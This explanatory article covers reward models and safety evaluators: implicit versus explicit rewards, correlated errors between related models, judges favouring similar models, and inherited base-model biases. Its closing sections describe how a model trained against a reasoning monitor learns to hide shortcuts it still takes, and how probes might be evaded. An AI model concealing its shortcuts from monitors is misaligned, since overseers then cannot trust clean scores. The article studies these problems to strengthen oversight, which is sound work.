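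An ordinary, or explicit, reward model takes the network's final activation $h_{x,y}$ for a prompt and response and multiplies it by a learned vector $u$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses an implicit reward instead:

$$r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x,y) = u\cdot h_{x,y}, \qquad r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If training triples the probability of a response and $\beta$ is 0.1, the response's implicit reward is $0.1 \times \log 3 \approx 0.11$. Implicit and explicit reward models can start from the same network and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, yet *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that they generalise quite differently.

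The reason is easiest to see with responses of one token. The network assigns each token $a$ its own vector $U_a$, and the difference in log-probability between two tokens is

$$\log\pi(a\mid x) - \log\pi(b\mid x) = (U_a - U_b)\cdot h_x.$$

Suppose training changes these vectors but leaves the activations $h_x$ alone. Training on a preference for "yes" over "no" then changes only the vectors for those two words. The vectors for "certainly" and "never" do not change, so the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero and accuracy on that pair is 50%. An explicit reward model has a single vector $u$ for all responses, so if "certainly" and "yes" have similar activations, raising the score for one also raises the score for the other.

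With longer responses, the implicit reward can even move the wrong way. Researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit ones got about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

Real preference data gave a more mixed picture. The table shows average accuracy for six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

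| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed within a subject, but as well or better when the subject changed. The first case resembles training, where a policy mostly answers the same kinds of prompt in new words, but none of these tests used responses from a policy as it drifted.

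One rival explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The study tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward models told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but produced no valid routes. As with Mistral, the same weights performed differently at recognising and generating.

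### The case for independence

The argument for an independent evaluator rests on the premise that an evaluator catches only errors it wouldn't make itself. If related models tend to make the same errors, an evaluator related to the chat model will miss more of that model's mistakes than the evaluator's general accuracy suggests.

The share of harmful responses that reach users is

$$P(\text{harmful and shown}) = P(\text{model errs})\times P(\text{filter misses}\mid\text{model errs}).$$

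In the earlier example, a chat model errs harmfully in 2% of cases and a filter misses 10% of harmful text. If their errors are independent, harmful text gets through in 0.2% of cases. If the filter instead misses 60% of this particular model's errors, the figure rises to 1.2%. An unrelated filter that missed 20% of all harmful text would have twice the miss rate on a benchmark but would let harmful text through in only 0.4% of cases.

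The premise about catching errors is nearly true by definition for factual mistakes, since a judge that holds the same false belief will mark the answer as correct. Safety failures differ because a chat model fails by writing harmful text, while a filter fails by not recognising it. Mistral often wrote harmful text that it could recognise as harmful. An evaluator built from the same network may therefore inherit the model's false beliefs but not its willingness to comply with harmful requests.

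There is good evidence that related models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. This agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 higher for models with the same architecture.

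Choosing an unrelated model doesn't remove the problem. In a second set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Having the same developer added just 2.2 points to this rate, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the correct answer would both be marked wrong.

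Post-training, the stage after pretraining, can also make models more alike. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) studied hiring decisions by ten model families and found that post-training increased agreement between them and was associated with lower callback rates for older applicants. A developer who buys a filter from another company therefore gets some independence, but perhaps not much.

### Similar models as judges

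Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity affects judging. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise simply because two models are both good. Theirs compares the observed probability of giving the same answer, $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$, with the probability expected from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$:

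$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2/3 = 81.3\%$ of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.087/0.187, or 0.46.

Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. On average, the judges' marks had a correlation of 0.84 with how similar the model being judged was to the judge. Some of that reflects real accuracy, because good models resemble one another. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

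The effect was weaker for larger judges in two of the three model families tested at several sizes, falling from 0.60 to 0.42 for Qwen and from 0.65 to 0.35 for Llama. It stayed at 0.65 for Gemma. However, the team also found that errors become more alike as models improve, even between models from different developers.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability. Their questions test knowledge and reasoning, so the results apply more directly to judges of factual accuracy than to safety filters.

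They also found that difference helps when one model supplies another's training labels. Small models labelled the training data for larger ones, across 12 pairs and 15 tasks. The larger models improved more when the two had been less similar at the start, and a weaker form of this pattern remained after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a policy's own lineage trained it better with PPO. The two findings seem to conflict, but the training methods differ. A model learning from fixed labels gains from knowledge it lacks, while PPO also depends on scores that stay sensible as the policy changes.

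Anthropic's production experiments suggest that separate weights don't guarantee independence. Cunningham and colleagues compared two separate classifiers with a probe that shares Claude Sonnet 4's layers. The classifiers' scores were more strongly correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with the larger classifier's. Averaging the larger classifier's scores with the probe's also worked better than averaging them with the smaller classifier's, probably because the probe detects harm in a different way. The comparison doesn't show whether the probe shares Claude Sonnet 4's errors.

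### What a reward model inherits

A reward model starts from a language model and keeps some of its leanings after training on human preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten public reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models already had the same leanings.

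To rule out differences in training data, the team built their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With roughly 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's pair of reward models also kept a striking gap after training on over 630,000 comparisons, but that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its leanings as well.

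A reward model built from the same base as the policy can strengthen a bias they share. Suppose a policy answers "freedom" 60% of the time and "love" 40%, and its reward model inherits a slight preference for "freedom", scoring it 0.05 higher. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under the KL penalty would multiply the odds of "freedom" by $e$, raising its share to 80%. A reward model from another base that preferred "love" by the same margin would lower the share of "freedom" to 36%. Neither shift reflects human preferences. An independent base replaces the policy's bias with a different one, which helps mainly because developers can see the disagreement and investigate it.

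One-word answers are a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues don't measure how often these leanings change the verdict on an ordinary response. But a leaning that persists through tens of thousands of comparisons is unlikely to be noise.

The choice of base model also affects accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. A developer who uses only the policy's own model family may lose some of that accuracy, though benchmark accuracy predicts results after PPO poorly. At the end of 2024, about half of the 30 highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench were built from Llama 3 models, so averaging several leading reward models could easily mean averaging closely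 related ones.

A reward model's score also depends on the training stage of the model it is built from. A reward model built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, and one built from a version with supervised fine-tuning scored 84.2. Starting from a version that had gone through the later alignment stages lowered the score by 3% to 5%. If this holds for other model families, an earlier checkpoint of the chat model may be a better starting point for its evaluator than the finished version.

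### Measuring shared errors directly

A developer can measure a filter's miss rate on harmful responses from the model it judges, instead of guessing from their lineage how many errors the two share. A small number of harmful responses is enough to detect a serious problem. If the filter misses 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is 36% to 81%; if it misses 2 of 20, the interval is 1% to 32%. If 2% of the model's responses are harmful, finding 20 harmful ones takes about 1,000 labelled responses, sampled without using the filter.

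The same sample can show whether a second filter is worth adding. Suppose 2% of the model's responses are harmful and each filter misses 10% of them. With one filter, 0.2% of all responses are harmful and get through. Adding the second reduces that to 0.02% if the filters miss responses independently, but only to 0.12% if the second misses 60% of what the first misses. Blocking whatever either filter flags also blocks more harmless text, which is one reason to combine their scores instead, as Anthropic does.

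### Keeping a monitor out of training

Even an evaluator with unrelated weights loses its independence if the chat model trains against it. The model can learn to avoid whatever the evaluator detects, and the developer then has no way to check whether a clean score is accurate.

Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its written reasoning, which a monitor reads. Training then penalises any mention of a shortcut, after which the model mentions only 10 and takes another 25 without mentioning them. The monitor's count falls by two-thirds, while the true number falls only from 40 to 35. The share of shortcuts the monitor misses rises from 25% to 71%.

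The best reply comes from experiments in which researchers trained models against probes that they kept refitting. The models behaved better, and new linear probes could still detect harmfulness and deception. A monitor that reads written reasoning may be easier to evade, since a model can leave out a sentence and still take the shortcut. To evade a probe that is refitted as the model's activations change, the model has to change how it represents the behaviour. The probe runs lasted at most 50 steps, though. They support careful use of evaluators in training, but not training against the only monitor a developer has.

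A developer can sensibly train against one evaluator and reserve another for checking, but must also keep the reserved evaluator out of model selection. Suppose a developer has ten equally harmful checkpoints, each with a 10% chance of passing the reserved evaluator by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 65%, and choosing the checkpoint with the best score would pick it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that future systems could feed classifier signals directly into how a model samples its text. This might make the model safer, but the output would then be optimised against the classifier, and a developer would need a different one to measure the result.

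The reserved monitor can still be a probe on the chat model itself, because it can be kept out of training without having separate weights. But its labels need to come from a different source than those of the monitor used in training. If both monitors learned from the same labels, a mistake in those labels could distort the training and also keep the reserved monitor from detecting the problem.
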